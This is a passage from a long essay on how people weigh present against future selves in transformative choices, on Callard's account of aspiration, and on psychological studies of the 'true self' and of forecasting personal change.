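Suppose a woman can stay as she is or undergo a change. Her present self rates staying 10 and changing 4. If she stayed, her later self would rate that life 8, and if she changed, her later self would rate the changed life 12. Give the present self a weight of *w* and the later self the remaining 1 − *w*:

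staying = 10*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 + 2*w*

changing = 4*w* + 12(1 − *w*) = 12 − 8*w*

Changing wins if 12 − 8*w* is greater than 8 + 2*w*, which is true only if *w* is below 0.4.

| Weight of the present self | Staying | Changing | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 12 | Changing |
| 0.2 | 8.4 | 10.4 | Changing |
| 0.4 | 8.8 | 8.8 | Neither |
| 0.6 | 9.2 | 7.2 | Staying |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | Staying |

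The calculation assumes that the later self will rate the changed life 12, and Paul thinks nobody can know such a rating in advance. If the woman thinks she is equally likely to rate the changed life 2 or 12, she has to replace the 12 with the average, 7, and staying then scores higher whatever the weights are.

Counting past selves can also change the result. If her present and later selves have equal weight, staying wins by 9 to 8. Suppose that as a teenager she longed for the change and would have rated staying 3 and changing 9. If all three selves count equally, changing wins by about 8.3 to 7. Some people will welcome this as loyalty to who they were, and others will wonder why an ambition she gave up years ago should still decide the matter.

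The selves' ratings also need a common scale. If the later self's ratings were 4 and 6 instead of 8 and 12, she would still prefer the changed life by the same proportion, but changing would win only if the present self's weight were below 0.25. Someone therefore has to establish whether a vampire's rating of 12 means as much as a human's before anyone can set the weights.

### Who sets the weights

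In his project description at the University of Bristol, Pettigrew compares the task to combining climate scientists' judgements about future sea levels, and says that most of the book will be about how to assign the weights. The comparison helps explain why he averages, but it offers little guidance about the weights. Scientists are all estimating the same sea level, so we can give more weight to those with better records. The woman's selves care about different things, so there is no quantity they are all estimating that will later show which of them was right.

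In practice, the present self will set the weights, because she makes the decision. If she sets them according to her present values, she may give almost no weight to a later self whose outlook she despises, as the nobleman did. The later self might have chosen quite different weights. We could let both selves vote on the weights, but we would then need to know how much weight to give each vote.

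Suppose we instead weight each later self by how closely she is connected to the present one, in Parfit's sense of sharing such things as memories and intentions. A later self who is much like the woman might get 0.7, leaving the present self 0.3, and changing would win by 9.6 to 8.6. If a later self with the same ratings were less connected to her and got only 0.5, staying would win. This weighting reflects the alienation objection, since an alien self counts for less. But it also counts against any large change, however good, so a child deciding whether to grow up would have reason to refuse.

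### Being glad afterwards

If only the later selves counted, the present self's weight would be zero, and the woman would change. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, defends a view close to this about what is prudent. Bykvist considers someone who would prefer being single if she married and would prefer being married if she stayed single. For illustration, if she married, she would rate marriage 5 and single life 7, and if she stayed single, she would rate single life 3 and marriage 6. Bykvist counts how a person feels about a life while she is leading it, not how she would have felt about it had she never led it. That leaves the 5 for marriage and the 3 for single life, so she should marry, even though she would then prefer being single.

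This is sensible, because the single life she would envy while married isn't as good as it would seem to her then. But Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, also warns of incoherence if a person's preferences determine which of two things is *better* for her while her desires determine whether either is *good* for her. Suppose a woman would like farming if she were a farmer, but would still prefer to be a sailor. If she were a sailor, she would hate the sea but hate the thought of farming even more. Sailing would then be better for her than farming, because she would prefer it in both lives. Yet farming would be good for her, because she would like it, and sailing would be bad for her, because she would hate it.

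Counting only the later self's view also favours anything that makes her enthusiastic enough, such as the drug that would make Ann love pointless meetings. Ann might then have a good life, but that is a claim about her well-being, and her enthusiasm could make it true even if the drug had replaced her values.

In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Elizabeth Harman (2009) asks whether the fact that someone will later be glad she made a choice is a reason to think the choice is right. Sometimes it clearly is. Harman knew that if she worked on her paper instead of going to a film, she would be glad the next day, and she rightly concluded that she should work. But a fourteen-year-old deciding whether to have a baby would be reasoning badly if she concluded that she should conceive now because she knows she would love the child and be glad she had him.

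Her gladness needn't be unreasonable or based on a mistake. At thirty she may admit that it would have been better to wait, and still be glad, because she loves the child she has. Harman thinks this attitude is reasonable. So the argument must fail at the step from the later preference to the present one. That step seems to rely on a principle Harman calls *Reflection for Desires*. According to this principle, a person should now prefer something if she reasonably believes that she will reasonably prefer it later, and that she won't then be in a worse position to know or evaluate things than she is now.

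A similar principle for beliefs has some appeal, because beliefs are supposed to be true, and a future self who is better placed to know the truth is something like an expert. But reasonable preferences depend partly on whom we love, so they can change even if nobody learns anything. At fourteen, the girl doesn't yet love this child, so she doesn't have the reason to prefer his existence that she will have at thirty.

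Harman makes the same argument about parents deciding whether to give a deaf baby a cochlear implant. An adult shaped by deafness can reasonably be glad that nobody cured it, and so can his parents. Harman denies that this gives the parents of a deaf baby a reason to refuse the implant, because the baby has not yet become that adult. She believes that it is worse to be deaf, which she knows is controversial, but her case against the principle depends only on the claim that it is false that the parents should prefer to refuse the implant.

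The girl would also be glad if she waited, because she would love the child she had later. Harman denies that this makes both choices reasonable, or that the girl should choose whichever would make her more glad. Harman imagines a mother of four who can barely support her family and knows that a fifth child would leave them all considerably worse off. If she had the child, she would be intensely glad of it, and if she didn't, she would be only mildly glad, because prudence stirs weaker feelings than love does. This should worry anyone using Pettigrew's weights, because the later self's 12 may partly measure how attached people become to what they have.

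Harman therefore treats later gladness as evidence, but evidence that people can have reason to discount. It counts for less if it would come from misleading information, from attachment to a particular person, or from an inability to identify with who one would otherwise have been. That last condition holds in many transformative choices. The vampires can no longer identify with the humans they might have remained, so their claim that they would never go back is weak evidence that you should become one.

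Harman can fault the girl because Harman thinks there are things the girl should care about, such as her education, and that waiting would be better in those respects. This is harder to say about Harman's example of a man who could join the Army Reserves in peacetime. Joining would make him tougher and more respectful of authority, and he would come to value these traits, though he now likes challenging authority and doesn't mind being lazy. Harman thinks he too would reason badly if he joined on the grounds that he would later be glad he had. But his future gladness is poor evidence only if there is something else for it to be evidence of. As Harman notes, a subjectivist who thinks that satisfying his later desires would itself make joining good for him can accept his reasoning.

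Even this subjectivist should hesitate to treat approval as proof that the new values are the person's own. The same difficulty arises for nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. Pettigrew discusses a concern raised by Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein about judging a nudge by whether the person it affected thinks it legitimate. If the nudge led to a transformative experience, that person may approve of the nudge only because the experience changed her values.

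Rejecting new values because the earlier person couldn't understand them would be just as hasty. Suppose two women see nothing appealing in raising children. One has a child and comes to love the life over years of caring for him. The other acquires the same devotion overnight, the way Beth, in Mele's example, acquired her devotion to philosophy. Before the change, neither could have understood her later self, and afterwards both are glad. If only the first woman's values are her own, the difference must lie in how she came to have them, which Agnes Callard argues this picture leaves out.

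## Learning to value something one does not yet value

Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who try to learn to value something they don't yet value. Her main example is a student who takes a music class because she hopes to come to love classical music. Katsafanas's *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (2019) names this student Jane and compares her with Brad, a classmate. Brad wants a good grade and wouldn't mind getting it without learning what is good about music. Jane wants a good grade too, but she would refuse any way of getting one that didn't also help her appreciate music.

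For now, Jane has to make herself listen. She promises herself chocolate if she gets through a bit more of the symphony, and daydreams about walking into a concert hall as a music lover. Someone who already loved music wouldn't need these tricks. Jane couldn't explain to her own satisfaction what she expects to get out of the class. She can tell there is something in the music, she knows she is missing most of it, and she is trying to hear more.

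In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) draws on Samuel Scheffler's account of valuing. To value music, Jane must believe that it is good, respond to it emotionally, see it as giving her reasons to act, and regard these responses as justified. She already believes that music is good, but reading a concert programme won't give her the rest, so she has to practise.

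### A reason with two faces

If we say Jane is listening to the symphony she was assigned for the grade, we make her sound like Brad. If we say she is listening because music is worth hearing for its own sake, we credit her with a love of music she doesn't have yet. Giving both reasons doesn't help, because someone who fully had both would already love music, and it would be odd for her to take a music appreciation class.

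Callard concludes that Jane has a single reason of an unfamiliar kind, a *proleptic reason*. This is a reason to pursue a value that someone only partly grasps and hopes to grasp better. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Callard explained that such a reason has a proximate face, which concerns what moves Jane now, and a distal face, which concerns what will move the person she is trying to become. The grade belongs to the proximate face, and Jane is embarrassed that it matters to her.

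Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, argues that these reasons are not internal, because we can't reach them by extrapolating rationally from Jane's present desires. Learning to value music doesn't satisfy values Jane already has. Callard imagines two women who enjoy music equally, but one is content with that and the other wants to appreciate music more. Only the second has a reason to take the class.

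Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, replies that the second woman is dissatisfied, and that her dissatisfaction is as much a part of her present motives as any desire. An internalist can therefore explain why only she should enrol. This seems right about enrolling. But an extrapolator couldn't predict what she will eventually love about music from her dissatisfaction alone, without also knowing how studying music affects people.

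### Ambition, drift and the single leap

Callard distinguishes aspiration from *ambition*, in which a person makes a large change whose value she fully grasps in advance. Someone who wants to make a million dollars and knows exactly what she would get out of it is ambitious in this sense. If she succeeds, she will value the money just as her earlier self did. Ambition can turn into aspiration, as when someone takes up a career for its rewards and discovers how much he has to learn about the life that comes with it.

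People can also change themselves to suit values they already have, which Callard calls self-cultivation. She gave up vegetarianism because refusing her Hungarian relatives' food made her a bad guest, and she even tried to enjoy the meat. Her commitment to hospitality stayed the same. When she began a doctorate in classics, by contrast, she could have said only that she wanted something like "a fulfilling life". She started to see what was valuable about the work only after she had translated thousands of pages, written Greek prose in the style of Herodotus and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She came to judge her old projects by the value she was pursuing, rather than using an old value to decide what to change, as she had with vegetarianism.

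A person who stops eating meat because the shops run out of it has merely undergone a change. Callard says much the same of a young adult who goes to Europe to "find herself" with nothing more specific in mind, because she is waiting for values to make an impression on her. Taking a drug is more active, but *Aspiration*, a review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine, explains that this isn't aspiration either. A smoker who takes a drug to reduce his cravings changes himself to get something he already wants. The same would be true of Ann if she took the drug that makes pointless meetings lovable in order to have a happier week.

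Callard objects that Paul and Ullmann-Margalit treat a long activity as one decision. They imagine a person using her old values to decide whether to become someone with new ones. On Callard's view, as Thomason's review *Aspiration* describes it, people who decide to become parents have usually spent a long time imagining parenthood and watching children. They make the decision in the middle of this process, when a parent's preferences are not fully theirs but not totally alien to them either. Callard thinks such a person tries to decide as she would if she could wait until she knew the value fully, and that her reasoning is imperfect but not irrational.

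Wolfson objects that people can walk away from babysitting, whereas having a child commits them all at once, and that many parents say their first meeting with their newborn transformed them instantly. Callard seems right about how couples arrive at the decision, and her account makes it less mysterious how they can decide without the value that Paul says they can't yet assign to being parents. Paul could accept all this and still say that the largest change comes after the decision. Someone who had admired her vampire friends for years might have a proleptic reason to join them, but the bite would still change her more than those years had.

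### The later self as judge

Most of the tests of ownership so far gave the earlier self some authority over the later one, as when the young nobleman disowned the landowner in advance. Callard reverses this, telling Marshall that anyone who wants to know what an aspirant is doing, and why, should ask the aspirant's future self. If Jane now hears the slow movement as padding and later hears it as the heart of the symphony, the later Jane is entitled to correct the earlier one, who took the class in order to be corrected. On this view, we should ask whether the old self was trying to reach the new values, not whether she would have approved of them.

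Jane's case differs from the self-ratification that Carlsmith thought too easy, because she deferred to her future self before she changed, and then worked to bring the change about. Beth did neither before she came to approve of her devotion to philosophy, because the brainwashers gave it to her while she slept. The young nobleman was trying hard not to become the landowner, so the landowner can't claim to be who he wanted to be.

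Callard complicates this by allowing that a new desire may be the fullest expression of an old one. On her reading of Plato's *Alcibiades*, Socrates tells an ambitious young man that in wanting to rule the world he really wants wisdom and virtue. Perhaps that was true of Alcibiades, but the landowner could similarly tell his younger self that in wanting to give the peasants land he really wanted to look after them, as a good landlord does. The reversed test needs some way to rule out the landowner's claim, since the later self's word isn't enough to establish what the younger self wanted.

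### What an advisor cannot do for someone

Callard's account suggests why a value can be foreign to a person when an advisor holds it, yet his own when he comes to it himself. Suppose a workmate shows the labourer that 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, and that adding the next odd number always gives another square. He finds this pretty, wonders what else is like it, and signs up for an evening class. Ten years later he loves proofs. He could not have understood this love at the start, but it is a plausible answer to what he was wondering about then. A fully informed advisor may love the same proofs, but only because a philosopher stipulated that he understands them.

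The advisor may still be useful if he recommends the class and finds something to get the labourer through its dull first month. He would not have to justify the love of proofs to the labourer beforehand, as Shemmer's standard seems to require, because a proleptic reason depends partly on a value that the labourer can't yet assess. This helps the tactless Nora who admires her considerate aunt, since she has begun trying to become more sympathetic, but not the Nora who is proud of her bluntness.

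Suppose a computer could simulate the labourer's ten years of classes in enough detail that the simulated man got bored, persevered and eventually loved proofs. The simulated man would then have made the effort. A defender could add that he is as continuous with today's labourer as the labourer of ten years from now will be. That may show that the love of proofs belongs to the simulated man, but it doesn't follow that it also belongs to the labourer who never took the classes, just as he doesn't know Greek merely because he would have learned it if he had tried.

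He can still learn something from the simulation. If he has already started the class, it can show him where his own effort might lead, much as a student a few years ahead of him might. If he has never taken any interest in mathematics, the simulation has to provide his first glimpse of it, and whoever chose mathematics rather than opera has chosen a direction for him. A procedure that calculated the final values without simulating the years of study would involve nobody's effort. This is a smaller problem when the result serves only as evidence, because a forecast of what someone would come to love can be accurate before he loves it. Yudkowsky's CEV also refers to what we would want if we were "more the people we wished we were", which at least starts from a direction people have chosen, though wishing to be a certain sort of person is much less than working to become one.

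### Aspiring to something worthless

Callard denies that anyone can aspire to something bad. According to *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, a chapter of her book, aspiration is a kind of learning, and nobody can learn the value of something that has none. If a gangster's life has no value, a recruit can't aspire to it. Callard therefore holds that people are responsible for their good values to the extent that they aspired to them, and for their bad ones to the extent that they are to blame for not aspiring to something better.

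Wolfson doesn't see why Callard needs this restriction, because a person's values could also mean whatever he values and organizes his world around. In that sense, the Mafia's code of silence is a value too. The same difficulty arises when an aspirant is mistaken but not criminal. One example is a man who spends ten years studying under a fraudulent mystic and ends up convinced that he perceives a hidden order in the stars. He knew early on that his grasp was partial, and he worked as hard as Jane did. On Callard's theory, he only thought he was aspiring, because there was nothing to learn.

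If so, the difference between him and Jane lies in the value of music, and we can't find it by comparing their efforts. Callard can say this, but a subjectivist who hopes to explain value by what an improved person would want can't, because she can't assume that music is valuable independently of what that person would want. If she keeps the part about effort and drops the part about learning, the mystic's pupil owns his values as securely as Jane owns hers. That result is tolerable if we only want to know whose values they are, since a person's own values can be bad or confused. But effort without learning gives much less support to the idea that what someone would come to value through effort is good for him.

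Effort may not be necessary for ownership either. Callard told Marshall that a child with talent, leisure and a musical family is likely to be less responsible for learning to love a piece of music than a child who had to struggle for it. That is plausible as a claim about credit, but the fortunate child's love of the piece doesn't seem any less his own.

### Whether aspiration needs a special kind of reason

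Katsafanas agrees that people try to acquire new values but doubts that this requires proleptic reasons. He used to hate running but liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge, so he tried to enjoy running. As he got fitter, it hurt less, and he began to notice pleasures in it that he had missed, such as keeping going despite fatigue. He thinks he had enough ordinary reasons to run at each stage, and gained more over time, without needing a proleptic one.

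Callard, speaking to Marshall, compared an aspirant to an arrow in flight. She thinks no list of the arrow's positions, however long, can express its motion. Similarly, a list of Katsafanas's reasons on each day might leave out that he was trying to become someone who loved running. But he could add this to the list, since he wanted from the start to enjoy running. The analogy therefore explains Callard's view better than it shows that Katsafanas is wrong.

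Katsafanas also argues that reasons often combine without simply adding up. A good athlete wants to win and also wants opponents who might beat him, and we don't need a new theory of reasons to understand this. It is also not unusual to have only a rough idea of one's goal. Jane can say that music seems valuable, that people she respects love it, and that she wants to find out why. Katsafanas thinks this is enough to make her action intelligible.

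Wolfson objects that Callard promises a student with a partial grasp of music and then describes one with hardly any. Callard's student believes that music is valuable, feels guilty about not enjoying it and pinches herself to stay awake. Wolfson instead imagines a student who is baffled and intrigued by a piece of music and takes the class to find out what she is missing. This student is easier to recognize, and she knows why she is there. She also fits the ownership test better than Callard's student, because she is already responding to music, not just to the thought that she ought to.

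But her interest began with something that happened to her, and Wolfson thinks this is always the case. Callard concedes that aspiration starts before the aspirant has control over it, and claims only that people are *partly* responsible for having created themselves. So a workmate's chance remark about odd numbers helped determine which values the labourer would later call his own. This doesn't mean those values belong to the workmate, who had no say in the ten years that followed.

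The problem matters more when other people decide what is worth aspiring to. Katsafanas notes that Callard's aspirants always have models to follow, and that she seems never to discuss anyone who aspires to value something nobody else values. According to the magazine The Point, Kate Manne finds the concept of aspiration "unbearably middle class" and thinks Callard neglects its pernicious forms. Suppose Lena, whose husband controls their money, still minds asking him for a bus fare, but admires wives who don't mind and works for years to become like them. She has models, a partial grasp of their contentment, and perseverance. Callard could reply that Lena isn't aspiring, because there is no value in not minding, but Lena's husband would probably say that she had at last become herself.

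## What people count as their true self, and how well they foresee change

Lena's husband approves of the change in her and says she has become herself. Psychologists have tested how common this way of judging is. They describe someone who has changed and ask participants whether the change came from the person's *true self*, the part that people take to be who she really is. The experiments show a good deal about what people base these judgments on, but they can't settle which values are Lena's own.

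### Changes for the better

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) proposed that people think everyone is good deep down, and that they use their own morals to decide what counts as good. In one experiment, 130 people read short stories about someone who had changed for the better, for the worse, or in a morally neutral way, such as switching from one kind of computer to another. They could say that each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" made up of things learned from society or other people, or from neither. They chose the true self more often when the change was for the better.

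Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the experiment with 803 Americans. Each participant read four stories each about good, bad and neutral changes, and on average attributed 2.72 of the good changes, 2.14 of the bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones to the true self. The effect is usually measured by partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers associated with the kind of change, after setting aside other known sources of variation. It was 0.39 in the original experiment and 0.20 in the repetition, which is still large for psychology.

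The results varied a lot between stories. In the one about alcoholism, 65 per cent of the people who read about a change for the better attributed it to the true self, compared with 35 per cent of those who read about a change for the worse. The story about a boss showed the opposite pattern, with 44 per cent for the improvement and 59 per cent for the decline. Perhaps people suspect that someone told the boss to behave better.

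Lee and Feldman also had participants rate the true self and the surface self separately, from 0 to 100. Good changes averaged 68.4 for the true self and bad ones 54.9, but both averaged between 47 and 48 for the surface self. Participants therefore saw less of the real person in bad changes, but didn't dismiss them as habits picked up from society.

A further experiment concerned politics. Participants read about changes that liberals tend to welcome, such as giving up sexist views, and changes that conservatives tend to welcome, such as becoming religious or patriotic. They rated how far they agreed that something deep within the person had always been calling for this, and that the true self had now emerged. Lee and Feldman's participants gave these average ratings on a nine-point scale:

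| Participants | Changes towards liberal values | Changes towards conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals (414) | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Independents (160) | 5.75 | 5.64 |
| Conservatives (218) | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Liberals and conservatives each saw more of the true self in the changes they favoured. Among the 201 people in the original experiment, this effect had a partial eta squared of 0.04, with a margin of error that reached almost to zero. In Lee and Feldman's replication, it was 0.35. American politics may have become more divided by 2022, when they collected their data, but they also used a different rating scale, so the increase is hard to interpret.

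The two sets of stories also differ in more than political direction. The liberal ones included changes that plenty of conservatives would welcome, such as a greedy person becoming generous and someone ceasing to vandalize abortion clinics. This may be why ratings of the liberal changes depended little on the raters' politics, rising from 5.54 among extreme conservatives to 6.22 among extreme liberals, while ratings of the conservative changes fell from 7.03 to 4.34.

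In one of the conservative stories, a person moves from homosexuality to heterosexuality. Shemmer's prejudiced man would probably think that the person's true self had emerged, while his informed self, who came to respect gay people, probably wouldn't. The two might also disagree about their own case, each thinking that he is the true self.

### Losing a conscience, losing a memory

Psychologists have also studied which changes make someone seem like a different person. Parfit's account of continuity counts links of many kinds, including memories and intentions, and gives no special place to morals. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports that most people do give morals a special place. In one of its five experiments, 148 Americans read about Jim, an accountant who has part of his brain replaced after a car accident, with different effects on his mind in different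 versions. Participants rated their agreement that he was still Jim, from 1 for complete agreement to 7 for complete disagreement. The average was 2.3 when his mind was unchanged, 2.7 when he couldn't recognize objects, 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his moral conscience.

A man with no desires thus seemed more like Jim than a man with no conscience. This suggests that people would find an advisor without a conscience more alien than one with strange tastes. It doesn't refute theories that tie a person's good to her desires, since whether a man is still Jim is a separate question from what is good for Jim.

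In another experiment, closer to everyday life, Strohminger and Nichols asked 79 people to imagine meeting a friend after forty years and to rate, from 0 to 100, how much each of a list of changes would alter the friend's true self. Liking classical music scored 35.6, becoming empathetic scored 57.7, and having become a racist scored 74.1. By this measure, Jane's music class would change who she is much less than learning sympathy would change the tactless Nora.

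Changes for the better can therefore seem to alter a person a great deal. The seven good moral changes on the list (counting spirituality among them) average 59.7, not far below the 64.9 for the seven bad ones. When Strohminger and Nichols asked 209 other people about imaginary pills that each removed one trait, they rated a pill that removed psychopathy as changing a person more (73.6 out of 100) than one that removed empathy (64.3). These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that improvement only uncovers what was already there. Perhaps people think that becoming empathetic would change their friend deeply and also bring him closer to who he always was.

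Memories mattered mainly when they involved other people. Losing memories of commuting to work scored 21.7, while losing cherished memories of time with parents scored 53.4. People judged that someone who could no longer recognize celebrities had hardly changed (18.9), but that someone who could no longer recognize loved ones had changed almost as much as someone cured of psychopathy (69.0).

Strohminger and Nichols also asked 118 people to imagine that someone's true self had survived reincarnation, and to say which of two traits was more likely to have survived with it. Participants chose honesty in 89 per cent of the pairs that included it, intelligence in 38 per cent and messiness in 6 per cent. Those who believed in reincarnation answered much like those who didn't.

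### Kinder after the accident

In 1848, an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, a railroad worker. He became so much crueller that people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage". Philosophers have often taken his story to show that a large enough change seems to replace one person with another. In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) tested whether the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

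Tobia gave 140 people either a version in which a kind Phineas became cruel or one in which a cruel Phineas became kind. Participants then answered on a scale from 1 (agreeing with Art that the man after the accident is still Phineas) to 7 (agreeing with Bart that Phineas no longer exists). The average was 3.26 when Phineas got worse and 2.61 when he got better, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Both averages are below the midpoint of 4, so participants in both groups tended to think that Phineas had survived.

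He then tested Parfit's Russian nobleman story on another 140 people. Half read the original, and half read about a young man who opposes socialism and arranges to keep the land from the peasants, but in middle age wants to give it to them. Here Art also thinks that the older man can release his wife from her promise. Participants agreed with Art more when the man had become generous (2.85) than when he had become selfish (3.63), a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. Tobia counts giving the land away as the improvement, but someone who sided with the landowner would presumably say the same of keeping it.

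Tobia offers two interpretations of these results. If the direction of a change doesn't affect whether someone remains the same person, then people's intuitions about such cases are poor evidence about identity. Saying that Gage is no longer Gage may be an exaggeration, like saying "I'm not myself today". Alternatively, direction may be part of what makes someone the same person.

If the direction of a change really is part of identity, then subjectivists who explain all value by what an improved person would want have a circular account. They would need to know which changes were for the better before they could tell whether the improved person was still the original one, but her wishes were supposed to determine what is better. They therefore have reason to prefer the other interpretation, on which people's sense of who has survived is unreliable. But then they can't rely on that sense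 to conclude that galaxy Joe is no longer Joe.

### Strangers in the family

Most of these participants were reacting to stories. As Strohminger explained in The New Republic's *Would You Rather Lose Your Morals or Your Memory?*, such studies measure what people predict they would say, not what they would say if the events happened to them. To find out, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 people, mostly spouses, who were close to someone with a neurodegenerative disease.

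Strohminger and Nichols compared three diseases. The behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia often damages honesty, empathy and concern for social norms. Alzheimer's disease is best known for destroying memory, while amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mostly affects movement and served as a comparison. They asked relatives whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger, on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (all the time). The average was 1.41 for ALS, 2.02 for Alzheimer's and 2.30 for frontotemporal dementia. When they combined this question with three similar ones, frontotemporal dementia disrupted the patient's perceived identity by 1.54 standard deviations more than ALS and 0.45 more than Alzheimer's. Relatives reported about the same loss of everyday functioning for all three diseases, so overall severity doesn't explain the difference.

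Strohminger and Nichols then used a statistical model to separate the effects of different symptoms. Change in moral traits was by far the strongest predictor of perceived change in identity, with a standardized coefficient of 0.73. This means that a difference of one standard deviation in moral change went with a difference of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change. Trouble with language had a coefficient of 0.15, and neither memory loss nor changes in other personality traits had a measurable effect.

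The conclusion about memory is less secure than it looks. Among the 114 Alzheimer's patients alone, memory loss had a coefficient of 0.28, more than half the 0.52 for moral change in the same model. The memory coefficient was not statistically significant, but a sample of that size can't exclude a moderate effect. The same relative also rated both the patient's character and identity, so someone who already felt she was living with a stranger might have rated his morals more harshly.

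Strohminger and Nichols also found that perceived loss of identity statistically accounted for the link between moral change and a worsening relationship. They tested the reverse order, in which the damaged relationship makes the patient seem like a stranger, and got weaker coefficients. But each relative answered only one survey, so the study can't establish which came first.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to a person's view of herself, which is what the alienation objection is about. Strohminger and Nichols note evidence that moral values are central to that view too, though the effect may be weaker. For example, a husband may miss his wife's kindness most, while she may be more afraid of forgetting their life together.

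### A good essence or the judge's own values

These judgements may result from a general habit of thinking in terms of essences, according to a summary in the International Cognition & Culture Institute's *'True self' Journal Club*, though researchers have offered other explanations too. People tend to assume that a thing has a hidden, unchanging nature that makes it what it is, and they seem to regard a wide range of non-human things as essentially good too. Someone who says that an alcoholic's recovery revealed his true self would, on this account, be applying a belief about what everyone is like underneath.

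Joshua Knobe puts more weight on the values of the person judging. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) quotes his discussion of Mark Pierpont, a devotee of the ex-gay movement who felt homosexual desires and tried to overcome them. Knobe expects people to disagree about who Pierpont really is, depending on whether they think a gay life is truly valuable. On this account, when people describe someone's true self, they are partly judging which lives are worth living.

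The political experiment fits both explanations, because even someone who believes in a good essence has to use her own idea of goodness to say what it contains. Misanthropes are a better test, because they should expect to find something unpleasant deep down if judgements about the true self merely follow a person's general opinion of people. De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues, in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* (2018), found that even misanthropes tended to think that people have a morally good true self. So did participants in all four cultures they compared, three of which were "interdependent" cultures, where people are thought to define themselves more by their relationships. This counts in favour of the essence explanation, since it suggests that people don't simply base their view of the true self on their view of human behaviour.

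Lee and Feldman's results give this explanation more qualified support. On average, participants rated the goodness of their own true self at 82.8 out of 100 and that of the average person's true self at 71.8. But participants who gave the average person's true self higher ratings were only somewhat more likely to see the true self in good changes, with correlations of at most 0.28. The correlations would probably be stronger if a general belief in human goodness were the main cause.

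Lee and Feldman also found that participants tended to see slightly more of the true self in changes that fitted social norms. The correlations were weak, mostly between 0.07 and 0.30, but they don't support the idea that being true to oneself means defying convention, or that society keeps the real self hidden.

The evidence from other cultures is open to dispute. One contributor to the International Cognition & Culture Institute's discussion objects that many anthropologists find the contrast between independent and interdependent cultures too vague to be worth discussing. The contributor adds that people everywhere could regard morals as central to the self even if some cultures don't distinguish a true self from the rest. *Nina Strohminger’s response* claims only that the pattern holds across several cultures, not that it is universal.

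Resolving this dispute would clarify what liberals and conservatives are disagreeing about. If they share a belief in a hidden good essence, they are making claims about what is inside Pierpont, and at least one side is wrong. Both may be wrong, since he may have no such essence. If Knobe is right, they may agree on every psychological fact about Pierpont and disagree only about how it is good to live. More research on his mind then wouldn't settle who he really is.

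Noah Millman, whom The Dish also quotes, rejects the choice between the desires and the religion. He thinks the real Pierpont, from Pierpont's own perspective, is the man in conflict, because the desires and the repression both come from him. This seems a fair criticism of anyone who insists on picking one. It would also be a problem for an extrapolation that resolved the conflict, since either resolution would remove part of what Millman regards as the real man.

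Even saying what someone values may involve a moral judgement. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) discusses findings that people's moral judgements affect what they think someone values, whether they call him happy or weak-willed, and whether they think he deserves praise or blame. It traces these effects to beliefs about the true self. If this is right, two observers could watch the same man give away his money and disagree about whether he values generosity, because only one of them approves of the gift.

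### Expecting to stay the same

The young nobleman suspected that his ideals would fade and took precautions. Many people seem to expect less change in themselves. In 2013, the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported that people say they have changed more in the past than they expect to change in the future. They called this the *end of history illusion*.

A difference between remembered and expected change does not prove that anyone is wrong about the future. Suppose a woman of 40 says that she has changed by 6 points on some scale since she was 30, and expects to change by 3 more before she is 50. If she changes by 6 points in each decade, her forecast is too low. If she changes by 3 in each, she has exaggerated the past. But if she changed by 6 and will change by 3, because people settle down as they get older, she is right about both.

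There is some evidence that people's expectations follow what they know about ageing. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 rated their present personality and their personality either ten years earlier or ten years later. They thought they had become more open and more extraverted, and didn't expect either trait to change further. This looks like the illusion, but participants may have been right, at least about these traits. A review of earlier research had found that openness rises until adolescence and then stays much the same until old age, while the sociable side of extraversion rises in youth and falls only late in life.

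The illusion may also depend on culture. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* reports four studies in which British participants expected less change in their personality, their basic values and themselves as a whole than they remembered over an equal period. Chinese participants expected about as much as they remembered. The British participants also felt that their past selves were further away, and people seem to judge how much they have changed by this feeling. If so, part of the British result may come from how remote the past feels rather than from a failure to imagine the future. The comparison doesn't show which group was more accurate, because neither memory nor expectation measures how much people actually changed.

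*Personality traits are less stable than people think* offers a better check by comparing laypeople's beliefs about change with longitudinal data, meaning repeated measurements of the same people over time. For the five broad traits that psychologists use to describe personality, laypeople underestimated net change at a median rate of 90 per cent, and cumulative change, which also counts movements that later reverse, at a median rate of 100 per cent. For variables concerning the self and identity, the rates were only 14 and 36 per cent.

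This supports the claim that people underestimate how much their personalities will change, but gives much less support to the same claim about their sense of who they are. The comparison also used average change across a group. If half of a group became more conservative and half became more liberal by the same amount, the average would stay the same even though everyone had changed. A person could therefore know the averages perfectly and still have little idea how her own values would change.

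People may err in a more flattering direction when they predict how others will change. Todd Rogers, Don Moore and Michael Norton (2017) described a tendency to believe that other people will come to share one's own views. A liberal may expect people in her neighbourhood to become more liberal, while her conservative neighbour expects the same people to become more conservative, and they can't both be right. This belief would make it easier to accept a proposal to act on what everyone would want after more reflection, because supporters with opposite views could each expect everyone to end up agreeing with them.

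### Recognition as a test

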